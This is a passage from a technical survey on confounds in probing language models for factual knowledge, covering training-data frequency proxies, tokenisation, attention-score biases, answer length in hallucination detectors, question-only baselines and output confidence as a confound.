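| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness as a proxy for training frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the subject's Wikipedia article | Follows readers' interest and ignores the answer |
| Wikidata links | Roughly, Wikipedia editions with an article on the entity | Coarse, and ignores how much each article says |
| Wikidata statements | Facts the database records | Depends on how thorough its editors were |
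| String count | Appearances of a name in the training text | Includes namesakes and misses indirect mentions |
| Entity count | Mentions of the entity under any name | Costly, and requires access to the training text |
| Joint count | Passages containing both subject and answer | The passage may not state the fact |

The evidence for some of these proxies is weaker than later papers imply. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, used Wikidata links as a proxy because they could not count facts in the training data, and hypothesised that the links correlate strongly with training frequency. Ni and colleagues, who reuse their datasets, cite the earlier study as having shown this correlation.

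Counting how often a subject appears in the training text is also error-prone. Gottesman and colleagues searched for entities by name and checked whether the passages they found really mentioned those entities. When they searched for every known alias and ignored capitalisation, precision fell to as low as 27 per cent, because a word like "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. With their labelled index, precision stayed above 97 per cent.

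Joint counts overstate how often a fact appears in the training text. Kandpal and colleagues inspected one matching document for each of 300 questions. Only a third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. If that rate holds generally, a joint count of ten means about three documents that contain enough to answer the question. Their counts were consistent across five text collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so an open corpus may be a reasonable substitute when a model's own training text is secret.

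Subjects also vary enormously in training frequency. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, merging variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". A few countries were mentioned very often, and most far less often. This skew makes wide popularity bands especially risky and is a good reason to match on the logarithm of the count.

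### What matching on page views achieves

A researcher might pair a footballer whose birthplace the model gets right with one whose birthplace it gets wrong, matching them on page views. The LMEnt result implies that the two will often still differ in how many training passages mention the player together with his birthplace. That difference could explain a gap between the model's internal signals for the two players.

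Known and unknown facts matched on how often their subjects appear in the training data can still differ in joint count, which is how often the subject and the answer appear together. Whether this difference is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to rule out. If the concern is that the signal reflects only familiarity with the name, the researcher should match the subject's own count and let the joint count vary, because the model learned the fact by seeing it stated. Matching on the joint count as well would remove much of the variation in knowledge that the comparison needs.

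Page views measure a subject's mention count with error, and they don't measure the joint count, which is how often the subject and the answer appear together. A player whose birthplace the model knows is likely to have more mentions than his page views suggest, since mentions with his birthplace are part of the total. After matching on page views, any remaining gap in the signal between known and unknown facts may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the player, as in the earlier calculation with misfiled subjects. With an open corpus, a researcher can count both quantities and report the gap at equal subject counts, then again at equal subject and joint counts. If the signal tracks stored facts, the gap should remain in the first comparison and will probably shrink in the second.

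### How frequency could change a hidden state

How often a subject appears in the training data can affect an internal measurement even when recall works properly. The information that early layers add about Barack Obama may make his vector longer, regardless of the question. If the question is about a minor detail of his life that the model never learned, the answer will be wrong but the vector will still be long. If the model has learned exactly one fact about an obscure person, it could answer a question about that fact correctly even though the person's vector is short.

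A model also has to combine the tokens that make up a name. If a name appeared thousands of times in training, the model can learn to treat its tokens as referring to one person. For a rare name, it may have little more than its separate associations with the first name and surname. A probe could detect this difference and appear to predict correctness.

Frequency also shaped representations in earlier language models such as BERT. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, found that BERT's representations of frequent and rare words differ in their geometry, which distorts measures of similarity. For example, BERT was worse at telling countries in South America and Africa apart than countries in North America and Europe.

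The most direct evidence on facts comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They asked when a model represents a relation linearly, meaning that one simple formula takes every subject to its answer:

final hidden state ≈ W × (subject's hidden state) + b

The matrix W describes how the final hidden state changes when the subject's state changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The formula was tested by using it to edit a subject's state so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as guitar instead of trumpet for Miles Davis. Causality is the share of these edits that work.

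They fitted such formulas for about 25 factual relations in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they repeated the fitting at eight points in training and counted how often each subject and answer had appeared together in the training text up to then (the joint count). Across relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average joint count, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count and 0.59 for the answer's. Causality was nearly perfect once the average joint count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, however early in training that happened.

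Linear encoding and correct answers usually went together, but not for every relation. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, yet causality was only 44 per cent. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. For foods and their countries, the reverse was true at one point in training, when causality was 65 per cent and accuracy 42 per cent. Linear encoding would therefore have been a misleading sign of knowledge for both relations. The formula also worked equally well whether or not the model had answered the eight fitting examples correctly.

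Merullo and colleagues used causality and related scores, measured inside the model, to predict how often an answer appeared in the training text. On held-out relations, these predictions were within a factor of ten about 70 per cent of the time. Predictions based on the model's accuracy and the probability it gave the right answer did about 30 percentage points worse. Facts matched on output probability may therefore still differ in frequency. Predictions from the internal scores barely beat a simple baseline for joint counts.

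These correlations compare whole relations, so they don't establish that a rare subject is encoded less linearly than a popular one within the same relation. Studies that do compare subjects can confound popularity with whether the model knows the answer. Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, sorted PopQA questions by the average page views of subject and answer and followed Llama-2's predictions from layer to layer. The predictions moved towards the right answer in earlier layers on popular questions than on less popular ones. But the model presumably also knew more of the popular answers, and the comparison did not hold correctness fixed. Isolating the effect of popularity would require comparing popular and obscure subjects separately among wrong answers and among right answers.

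### Frequency as a nuisance and as a cause

Frequency can be something to remove from a comparison, or it can be the very reason the model knows one fact and not another. Suppose that storing a fact adds 0.5 to an internal signal and that a popular subject adds 0.3. Half the facts concern popular subjects. The model has stored 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest, and it answers correctly exactly when it has stored the fact. The average differences in the signal are:

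- known minus unknown, unmatched: 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68
- known minus unknown, at equal popularity: 0.5
- popular minus obscure: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60

A researcher who wants to know whether the signal reflects the stored fact needs the matched figure of 0.5, because matching removes the contribution of popularity. If a gap remains after matching on a good measure of frequency, the researcher may conclude that the signal distinguishes known from unknown facts about equally familiar subjects. This conclusion applies only to the facts that could be matched.

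The last line is the relevant one for explaining why models do worse on obscure subjects. Half of the 0.60 difference exists because the model has stored fewer facts about those subjects. Matching on popularity would remove the whole difference, including the part that explains the errors. A researcher who treats frequency as the cause can say that greater exposure goes with both more knowledge and a stronger signal, but has not shown that the signal helps produce the answer.

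A gap that vanishes after matching on frequency is harder to interpret. The signal in the earlier invented example, which depended only on popularity, could be a by-product with no effect on recall, or it could reflect a weak hidden state that results from the subject's rarity and makes recall fail. Both explanations would produce the same results. Under the second, the signal is a mediator between frequency and correctness, so matching on frequency hides a real cause of error. A matched gap of zero shows that the signal adds nothing to frequency as a predictor of correctness, but it doesn't rule out that the signal plays a part in recall.

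Experiments that change the training text can test whether the frequency of a fact affects whether a model learns it. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that contained both the subject and the answer of selected questions. Accuracy on those questions fell, and it fell most for questions that had many such documents. This supports a causal role for exposure, but the deletions removed about 30 per cent of the text, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Accuracy on questions with few such documents was also low to begin with, so it could not fall much.

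The deletions also made the subjects rarer, because every document that mentions Dante with Florence also mentions Dante. Accuracy could therefore have dropped because the model lost the fact, became less familiar with the name, or both. A better experiment would replace each deleted document with one that mentions Dante but not Florence, then check whether the internal signal falls along with accuracy.

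## Token frequency, name length and the wording of the question

Even if two footballers have the same page views and the same number of mentions in the training text, the tokenizer may split one name into two common words and the other into seven fragments. The question about one may also have a short, common answer, while the question about the other has a long, rare one. These differences exist before the model recalls anything, and they can affect both the internal measurement and the known/unknown label.

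### How tokenisation separates the groups

Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by merging pieces of text that often occur together, so common words become single tokens and rare words stay in pieces. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) gives the example of France, which is one token, and Mandelbrot, which is four (Mand, el, bro and t). With the tokeniser of the Pythia models, 87 per cent of the names in the paper's test set took two or more tokens, and the median was three.

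Rare names therefore tend to have more tokens. Some of those tokens are rare fragments, but others are very common. *What's in a Name?* (2020), a study of the earlier model BERT, found troublesome names whose first token was "To" or "In". Only the combination of tokens is rare in such a name, so the tokens can be far more common than the name itself.

Early benchmarks of factual knowledge avoided the issue of name length by keeping only entities that fit in one token. *X-FACTR* (2020) objected that this excludes even entities as well known as the United States. It also pointed out that the number of tokens depends on the tokeniser, so a sample matched on name length for one model may not be matched for another.

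Splitting a name into several tokens also affects what researchers measure. They usually take the hidden state of the name's last token, because a model reading from left to right can't identify the subject any earlier. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) explains that a model can't add information about Seattle at "Space", because the name could still turn out to be Space Jam. The information gathers at "le", the last token of "Needle". The single token "France" identifies its subject by itself, but "le" does so only after attention has brought in information from the earlier tokens.

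Four properties can differ between known and unknown facts for these reasons:

| Property | Why the groups may differ | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the name's tokens | Rare names contain odd fragments, or common ones in odd combinations | The vector the model starts from |
| Number of name tokens | Tokenisers split rare names more | Any maximum, sum or average over the name |
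| Prompt length | Long names and complicated questions add tokens | Attention weights, which always sum to 1 |
| Frequency and length of the answer | Common answers are easier to guess, and long ones easier to get wrong | Correctness labels and confidence scores |

Controlling one of these factors does not control the others. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) sorts 100 names by their token count in Qwen3-8B. The one-token group is mostly surnames, such as Einstein and Merkel, and the two-token group is mostly full names, such as Vera Rubin and Barack Obama. Nearly everyone in both groups is famous, so the groups differ in token count but not much in fame. However, they also differ in whether the first name appears.

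Invented names allow tighter control. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) teaches models about made-up creatures whose names all have two or three tokens, with no two sharing a last token. The answers it compares have the same number of tokens. *PhantomBench* (2026) gives nonexistent entities names built from frequent word patterns, such as "Methods in Intelligent Human". If an internal signal is as strong for these as for real entities, it probably reflects familiar wording rather than knowledge of the entity.

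### Whether the number of tokens matters in itself

More tokens do not always hurt performance. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) asked BERT for typical properties of nouns and found that splitting a noun into several tokens had only a slight negative effect, significant for four of 11 question templates. For Arabic names, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found the worst performance on names with a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word. That paper tested recognising names and finding answers in a passage, which don't require stored facts.

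Morand and colleagues separated token count from frequency. They took the hidden state of a name's last token and tested whether the model could write out the whole name from that vector alone. The best models managed this for up to 65 per cent of names. The researchers sorted the names by both token count and frequency in the Pile, Pythia's training text, and found that frequency was the main factor. The best model reconstructed only 9 per cent of random three-token sequences, which suggests that it treats familiar names as units.

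Another approach is to change the number of tokens in a name while keeping the person the same. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belong to the same person. With prompts in Marathi, the model accepted 35.1 per cent of the matching pairs in Latin letters but 8.5 per cent in Devanagari, where names take about three times as many tokens.

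A familiar spelling seems to matter more than a low token count, at least for judging identity. Automatic conversion to Latin letters cut the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, depending on the scheme, but accuracy didn't reliably recover. It did recover with the conventional Latin spellings, which the automatic schemes had produced for fewer than 5 per cent of names.

For recall itself, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked about the same fact under different names. Pythia-12B knew that David Guetta is a DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. They counted how often each name appeared in the training text, and how often the subject appeared under any name. Each figure below is the correlation of one count with accuracy, holding the other fixed:

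| Name used in the question | Subject's total mentions | Mentions under that name |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia title | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Alternative name | 0.15 | 0.06 |

These figures are for Pythia-12B. In OLMo 2 32B, the frequency of an alternative name mattered more than the subject's total mentions (0.11 against 0.07). Matching on total mentions may therefore be enough for questions that use Wikipedia titles, but not for questions that use nicknames or abbreviations. The analysis covers only about a seventh of the dataset, because it includes only names that an automatic tool found at least once in the training text. This excludes the rarest names, which are the most likely to be split.

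On this evidence, a high token count mostly indicates that a name is rare and is not a major cause of failed recall. Comparisons still need to control for token count because it can change an internal score by arithmetic alone.

### How length changes an attention score

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the attention from a prompt's final token to the subject and used it to predict errors. When a name has several tokens, they take the highest value among them, because the last token alone can be misleading. For the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., for example, Llama-2 attends mostly to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

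However, the maximum of a set of values tends to rise with the number of values. For n independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum is n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two tokens and 0.80 for four. A four-token name would therefore score 20 per cent higher on average than a two-token name, even if its individual tokens attracted no more attention on average.

Prompt length works in the opposite direction. An attention head gives each token a raw score and converts the scores into weights:

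weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens it can attend to

The weights sum to 1, so a longer prompt leaves less for each token. To see both effects together, suppose every token in a prompt has an independent strength between 0 and 1, and its weight is that strength divided by the total. The expected maximum over the name is then roughly:

| Other tokens in the prompt | Two-token name | Four-token name |
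|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

In the shortest prompt, the longer name scores slightly lower because its extra tokens add noticeably to the total. In the other two prompts, it scores 10 to 16 per cent higher. Unknown facts tend to involve longer names, so this bias raises their scores in a long prompt and can hide a real weakness in attention. In a very short prompt, it lowers their scores and can give a false appearance of weakness.

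The table also shows that prompt length matters far more than name length. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use one template per relation, so within a relation the prompt's length varies mainly with the name. But template length varies a lot between relations. One template is the brief "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", while another is a full question about a player's year of birth followed by the start of a reply. Pooling such relations can make attention look related to correctness merely because the easier relation has the shorter template.

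Real attention scores are neither independent nor evenly spread, so researchers have to measure the size and direction of the bias in each model. The simplest control is to compare names with the same number of tokens in the same template. A researcher could also compute the score for other stretches of the prompt with as many tokens as the name. Replacing the maximum with a sum or an average doesn't solve the problem, because a sum grows even faster with name length and an average dilutes the score when the model attends to one informative token, as with Oubre.

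### Length and frequency of the answer

As with the basketball players' birthplaces, a model that favours common answers will be right whenever the true answer is common. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* tests a version of this idea, the hypothesis that a model asked to compare two entities tends to choose the one it has seen more often, whichever is correct.

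The length of the true answer affects whether a fact is labelled known. Yuksekgonul and colleagues count an answer as correct only if its first tokens match the true answer exactly. A model that got each token right with an independent probability of 0.9 would be marked correct on 90 per cent of one-token answers but only 66 per cent of four-token ones. The effect is usually smaller because the end of a name is easy to predict from its beginning, but the known group still tends to have shorter answers.

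Length also distorts confidence scores, in a direction that depends on the formula. A longer answer has a lower total probability, because that is a product of token probabilities below 1, but its average token probability tends to be higher. Seo and colleagues show the rise in the average with a request to explain Obama and the absurd answer "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". Llama-3-8B gives "Harry Potter" a probability near zero, but once those words are in place, it gives the later ones probabilities close to 1, which raises the average for the whole answer.

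When models write free answers, length alone can rival methods designed to detect false ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several detectors on three sets of questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in their length | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| EigenScore (consistency of hidden states across samples) | 0.75 | 0.69 |
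| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning across samples) | 0.77 | 0.73 |

EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral, so much of what it detects may be length. The correlation doesn't rule out that it also detects something else.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, reached a different result. Answer length was competitive with other detectors only when the labels came from measures such as word overlap with the reference answer. When language models judged the answers, it performed worst. They also proved that random grading errors pull every detector's score towards 0.5 without favouring any, while errors that share a bias with a detector systematically distort its score. Word overlap often penalises long answers even when they are right, so a detector that rates long answers as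 less reliable scores better by matching those errors.

*The Illusion of Progress* shows the same bias by repeating sentences in the models' answers. This left the content unchanged, but on one dataset it raised the measured AUROC under word-overlap labels from 0.85 to 0.96. The paper finds that answer length also predicts errors when a language model judges the answers, which conflicts with the finding of Santilli and colleagues. One possible reason is that the paper counts refusals as errors, and a refusal usually takes a full sentence, while a correct answer may be a single name.

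The problem extends beyond questions about facts. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, answer length alone predicted false statements with an AUROC of 0.84, and adding confidence, question type and another variable raised it only to 0.86. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report an AUROC of 0.98 on the HaluEval dataset for a text-similarity score that uses nothing from inside the model. They examine a setup in which the prompt already contains both the correct answer and the false one.

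Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording the hidden state before the model writes anything. That state may still encode whether the question calls for a year, a country or a book title, and the type of answer predicts its length and how easy it is to guess.

### Shortcuts in the question

A classifier can often predict whether a model will be right from the kind of question alone. Seo and colleagues describe several such shortcuts:

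- Topic and relation. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, recognising a history question is enough to predict an error. In their version of ParaRel, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was very high for some relations and very low for others.
- Question type. On the Mintaka dataset, the model answered 73 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and 40 per cent of those that ask for a number. Guessing alone would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.
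- Incomplete answer keys. ParaRel lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field. A model that answers mathematics is also right, but the grader marks it wrong. A classifier can then learn that questions about someone's field of work often end in an "error".
- Time. "How old is Barack Obama?" has an answer that changes after training ends.

Incomplete answer keys put correct answers in the unknown group, a problem that requires better labels. Mintaka avoids many of these cases by using questions with only one possible answer. The other shortcuts can arise even with perfect labels, because some kinds of question are harder for the model.

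### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Seo and colleagues' question-only baseline is meant to measure all such shortcuts at once, without anyone having to list them. The sentence encoder sBERT turns each question into a vector, and a classifier learns to predict from these vectors whether Llama-3-8B answers correctly. Seo and colleagues call this classifier's AUROC the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. They train a second classifier of the same design on Llama's hidden state at the position where the answer begins, and subtract the AQE from that classifier's AUROC.

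They then made the shortcuts harder to use. ParaRel has 31 domains, such as field of work, which are closer to relations than to topics. In the original test, training and test questions come from the same 15 domains, and in the harder one, the test questions come from the other 16. For Mintaka, they removed yes-or-no and numerical questions and also separated the topics. Explain is their own set of open-ended requests, such as one to explain Simone Biles.

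| Test | AQE | Hidden-state probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, separate domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, harder version | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain, same topics | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, separate topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, the probe loses about half of its advantage over guessing on unfamiliar domains, which means that much of its apparent success depended on regularities that didn't carry over. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the difference in the original test is only 0.03.

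Seo and colleagues attribute the growing difference on ParaRel to weaker shortcuts. The difference also grows on HotpotQA, from 0.12 to 0.18, after they remove questions that offer a choice of answers. It hardly changes on Mintaka, where they report an original difference of 0.085 but their scores imply 0.104. On Explain, it falls by more than half.

Questions from new domains can also contain shortcuts even when their AQE is low. Each new relation still has its own success rate, but the classifier never had a chance to learn it. Scoring the probe within a single relation is a more direct control, because recognising the relation can't help the probe.

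The name-matching study shows how much the choice of test cases matters. Gopal and colleagues compared a probe with a classifier that used only five spelling features, and both reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.93 on the original Marathi test. When the researchers replaced the non-matching pairs with ones whose names looked more alike, the spelling classifier fell to 0.80 and the probe only to 0.91. Only the second test showed that the probe had access to information beyond those five features.

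### Whether the two kinds of information add up

The subtraction assumes that:

score(question and model information) ≈ score(question information) + score(model information)

The equation can't hold for raw AUROCs, because two useless sources would each score 0.5 and add up to a perfect 1.0. It makes more sense if the last term means the gain over the question alone, but then, as noted earlier, a stronger question baseline leaves less room for a gain.

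A standard statistical model makes this dependence explicit. If the two sources give independent evidence with normally distributed scores of equal spread, and z is the value at which the normal curve's cumulative probability equals the AUROC, then:

z²(both) = z²(question) + z²(model)

For ParaRel, this formula implies that the model information alone would have an AUROC of 0.78 in the original test and 0.69 on new domains. The model information would therefore be a weaker signal on new domains, even though the difference in AUROC doubled. The two sources are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

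Information from the question and information from the model will often overlap. Suppose Llama stored few facts about history, and its hidden state reflects this gap. The encoder can predict the same errors by recognising history questions, so the subtraction assigns all the shared information to the question. Seo and colleagues describe the AQE as a kind of Shapley analysis, which normally averages a source's contribution over every order in which the sources can be added, but they use only one order, with the question first. The reverse order would require a measure of the model information alone, which they don't have.

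### What a sentence encoder may know about names

The method also assumes that sBERT is too small to hold much knowledge, and that what it does hold is unrelated to Llama's. Seo and colleagues don't test this. The encoder can predict that Llama will correctly say where Barack Obama was born without having that knowledge itself, because it only has to represent his name differently from an obscure person's. Morand and colleagues cite earlier work showing that sentence embeddings preserve almost all the tokens of their input, so a classifier could probably use the name itself, its length and perhaps its rarity.

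If the encoder captures some information about how familiar a name is, the AQE includes part of the effect of subject popularity. This helps rule out popularity as an explanation, but it also means the AQE measures more than topic and wording. The encoder's information will match Llama's familiarity with names only imperfectly, so some effect of familiarity will remain in the difference and look like knowledge of the fact.

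Researchers could check this by running the baseline on several versions of each question:

- the question with the subject's name replaced by a placeholder
- the name alone
- the full question
- the full question together with the subject's popularity, the token counts of the name and prompt, and the frequency of the name's tokens

The placeholder version would measure what the relation and wording reveal, and the name alone would show how much the encoder gets from the subject. Adding Llama's hidden state to the last version could then show whether it improves prediction. If it does so within a single relation, among names with the same number of tokens, neither the kind of question nor the length of the name can explain the gain, though the model's familiarity with the subject still could.

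## Output confidence as a confound and as part of the mechanism

A footballer's page views and the length of a question are fixed before the model reads anything. Output confidence is different, because the model produces it in the same run, and from the same hidden states, that the researcher is examining. The last step of that run, which converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities, begins by scoring every token in the vocabulary:

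score of a token = (that token's output vector) · (last hidden state, rescaled)

The scores then become probabilities by the same formula that turns raw attention scores into weights.

The model's confidence in the next token is a function of the last hidden state. The difference between the scores of two candidate answers is linear in the rescaled state, so a linear probe could simply learn how much higher the model scores "yes" than "no".

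Models also tend to be more confident in their correct answers. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76. A late-layer probe with the same score might have learned only the output distribution.

### What matching on confidence can remove

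Matching on confidence is most justified when the aim is to detect errors. Output probabilities are very easy to collect, so a probe is useful only if it adds information to them. If known and unknown facts still differ internally at equal confidence, the difference carries information that confidence does not.

The argument against matching on confidence is that confidence is a mediator, because successful recall raises it. For example, a signal might be strong for half of a set of facts. A strong signal leads to a confident answer 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 10 per cent of the time. Confident answers are right 90 per cent of the time and hesitant ones 10 per cent, whatever the signal. The signal is then strong for 82 per cent of the right answers and 18 per cent of the wrong ones. Among confident answers, however, it is strong for 90 per cent of both right and wrong ones. Strengthening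 the signal would raise accuracy from 18 to 82 per cent, but a comparison matched on confidence would show no difference in the signal between right and wrong answers.

Because confidence is also a collider, matching can create a difference too. In this second invented set, a familiar name and a stored fact are unrelated, and either one is enough to make the model confident:

| Facts | Number | Answer |
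|---|---|---|
| Stored, familiar name | 250 | confident, right |
| Stored, unfamiliar name | 250 | confident, right |
| Not stored, familiar name | 250 | confident, wrong |
| Not stored, unfamiliar name | 250 | hesitant, wrong |

Over the whole set, half the names are familiar in both the known and the unknown group. Among confident answers, half the names in the known group are familiar, but all the names in the unknown group are. Familiarity therefore predicts that a fact is unknown, with an AUROC of 0.25 for predicting that it is known. In real data, familiar names usually go with stored facts, so selecting confident answers may only shrink a positive difference instead of reversing it.

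Whether to match therefore depends on the question:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers, matched on popularity and wording only | Does the signal differ when the model knows the fact, counting any part that shows up as confidence? |
| The same, also matched on confidence | Does the signal predict correctness beyond what the output shows? |
| Wrong answers only | Does the signal track something other than correctness? |
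| The signal changed by intervention | Does the signal influence confidence and the answer? |

### Measures of confidence that disagree

Two studies that both control for confidence may be controlling for different things.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | Read it from the output | Ignores the rest of the answer |
| Mean log-probability | Average over the answer's tokens | Predictable endings raise it |
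| Semantic entropy | Sample answers, group them by meaning and measure the spread | Coarse with few samples |
| Agreement | Count how many new samples match the answer | Cannot rank unanimous answers |
| P(True) | Show the model an answer and take the probability that it calls it true | Measures a separate judgement |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a rating | Can bunch at a few values |

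In Kazei's test, the mean log-probability was about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 0.90 and 0.86 per token, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Refusals also scored high, because the model writes "I don't know" fluently. If a grader counts refusals as errors, matching on log-probability can pair a confident correct answer with an "I don't know". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that as models learn to express uncertainty, most of their remaining errors are confident ones.

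Stated confidence can be an even worse guide to whether an answer is right. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that it took only two values in chains of arithmetic, with similar error rates at both. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), the average confidence rating in one DeepSeek setting was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Matching on ratings like these would control for very little.

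### Confident errors and hesitant correct answers

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separate how certain a model is from whether it has the knowledge. They asked each of three models every question six times, once for the most probable answer and five times with some randomness. They counted a model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right and as lacking it if all six were wrong. They set aside the questions with mixed results, which made up fewer than 6 per cent.

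The researchers then changed the prompt around questions that the model had always answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful it said Arctic fox. Depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt, 4 to 14 per cent of these answers became wrong. To check the knowledge labels, the researchers steered the models' attention heads towards their average state for correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21 per cent of errors where the model had shown that it knew the answer, and 5 to 7 per cent where it had not.

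To decide which errors were certain, they chose the threshold that minimises this sum, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

wrong answers above the threshold + right answers below it

Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors made despite knowledge were above the threshold, and many correct answers were below it. The share depended on the measure, as these results for Mistral-7B show:

| Measure | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions |
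|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 18% | 40% | 22% | 29% |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 18% | 42% | 22% | 27% |
| Semantic entropy | 11% | 20% | 23% | 31% |

Switching from token probability to semantic entropy halves the share for the base model on Natural Questions but slightly raises it for the tuned model. The probability scale also differs between models. About 20 per cent of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20 per cent of the tuned model's errors had one of at least 0.9. Researchers should therefore match on confidence within one model and repeat the comparison with a second confidence measure.

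If the two distributions overlap, some errors will exceed any threshold, so these shares alone don't show that confident errors are a distinct kind. Simhi and colleagues tested this by comparing prompts. For the base Mistral on Natural Questions, the confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 41 per cent on average, against 14 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size. That rules out pure noise, but a question that gets a confident answer under one prompt will probably get one under another, which could produce the overlap without any special mechanism.

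Confident errors can be paired with confident correct answers to match on confidence. The errors in *HACK*, however, involve facts the model had shown it knew, so these pairs could be used to study failed retrieval but not missing knowledge.

### Whether hidden states add to the output

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared hidden states with output measures on several question sets. Despite the title, "confidence" in the paper means an internal signal of correctness. The models did not answer the questions themselves. They read right and wrong answers taken from the datasets, and the researchers classified each hidden state by whether it lay closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones. The AUROCs for Qwen2-7B were:

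| Question set | P(True) | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

On ordinary questions, the output did nearly as well as the hidden states or slightly better. The large gap appeared only on TruthfulQA. In a separate comparison in the paper, P(True) scored 0.64 for the same model and dataset, still far below the hidden states. Across four models on TruthfulQA, P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy scored 0.44 to 0.64, while probes scored 0.80 to 0.94.

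Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to models confidently asserting popular misconceptions, so that the output reflects a false belief. It is less clear what the hidden states reflect. They might represent the truth even when the output favors the myth, but a probe trained on labelled answers could also learn how myths differ in content from the answers that debunk them. The researchers found that answer length explained little and that the probe still worked on rephrased answers, but the rephrasings only added openings such as "Simply put" and left the content unchanged. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also did poorly on the other three sets, averaging 0.39 to 0.66, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

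Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, comes closer to a confidence-matched test of a model's own answers. Three models answered about 6,100 questions that required a calculation from a company's financial filings, a different task from recalling facts. Wang sampled eight more answers to a question and called the original confident if all eight agreed with it. Among confident answers, the AUROCs were:

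| Model | Best output measure | Trained combination of output measures | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Selecting unanimous answers removes much of the variation in confidence, so the output measures were bound to perform worse here. The match is also imperfect, because an answer that the model would repeat nine times in ten still has a 43 per cent chance of passing the test (0.9⁸). But the probe's score still correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38 after Wang linearly removed every confidence measure, so imperfect matching is unlikely to explain the whole result.

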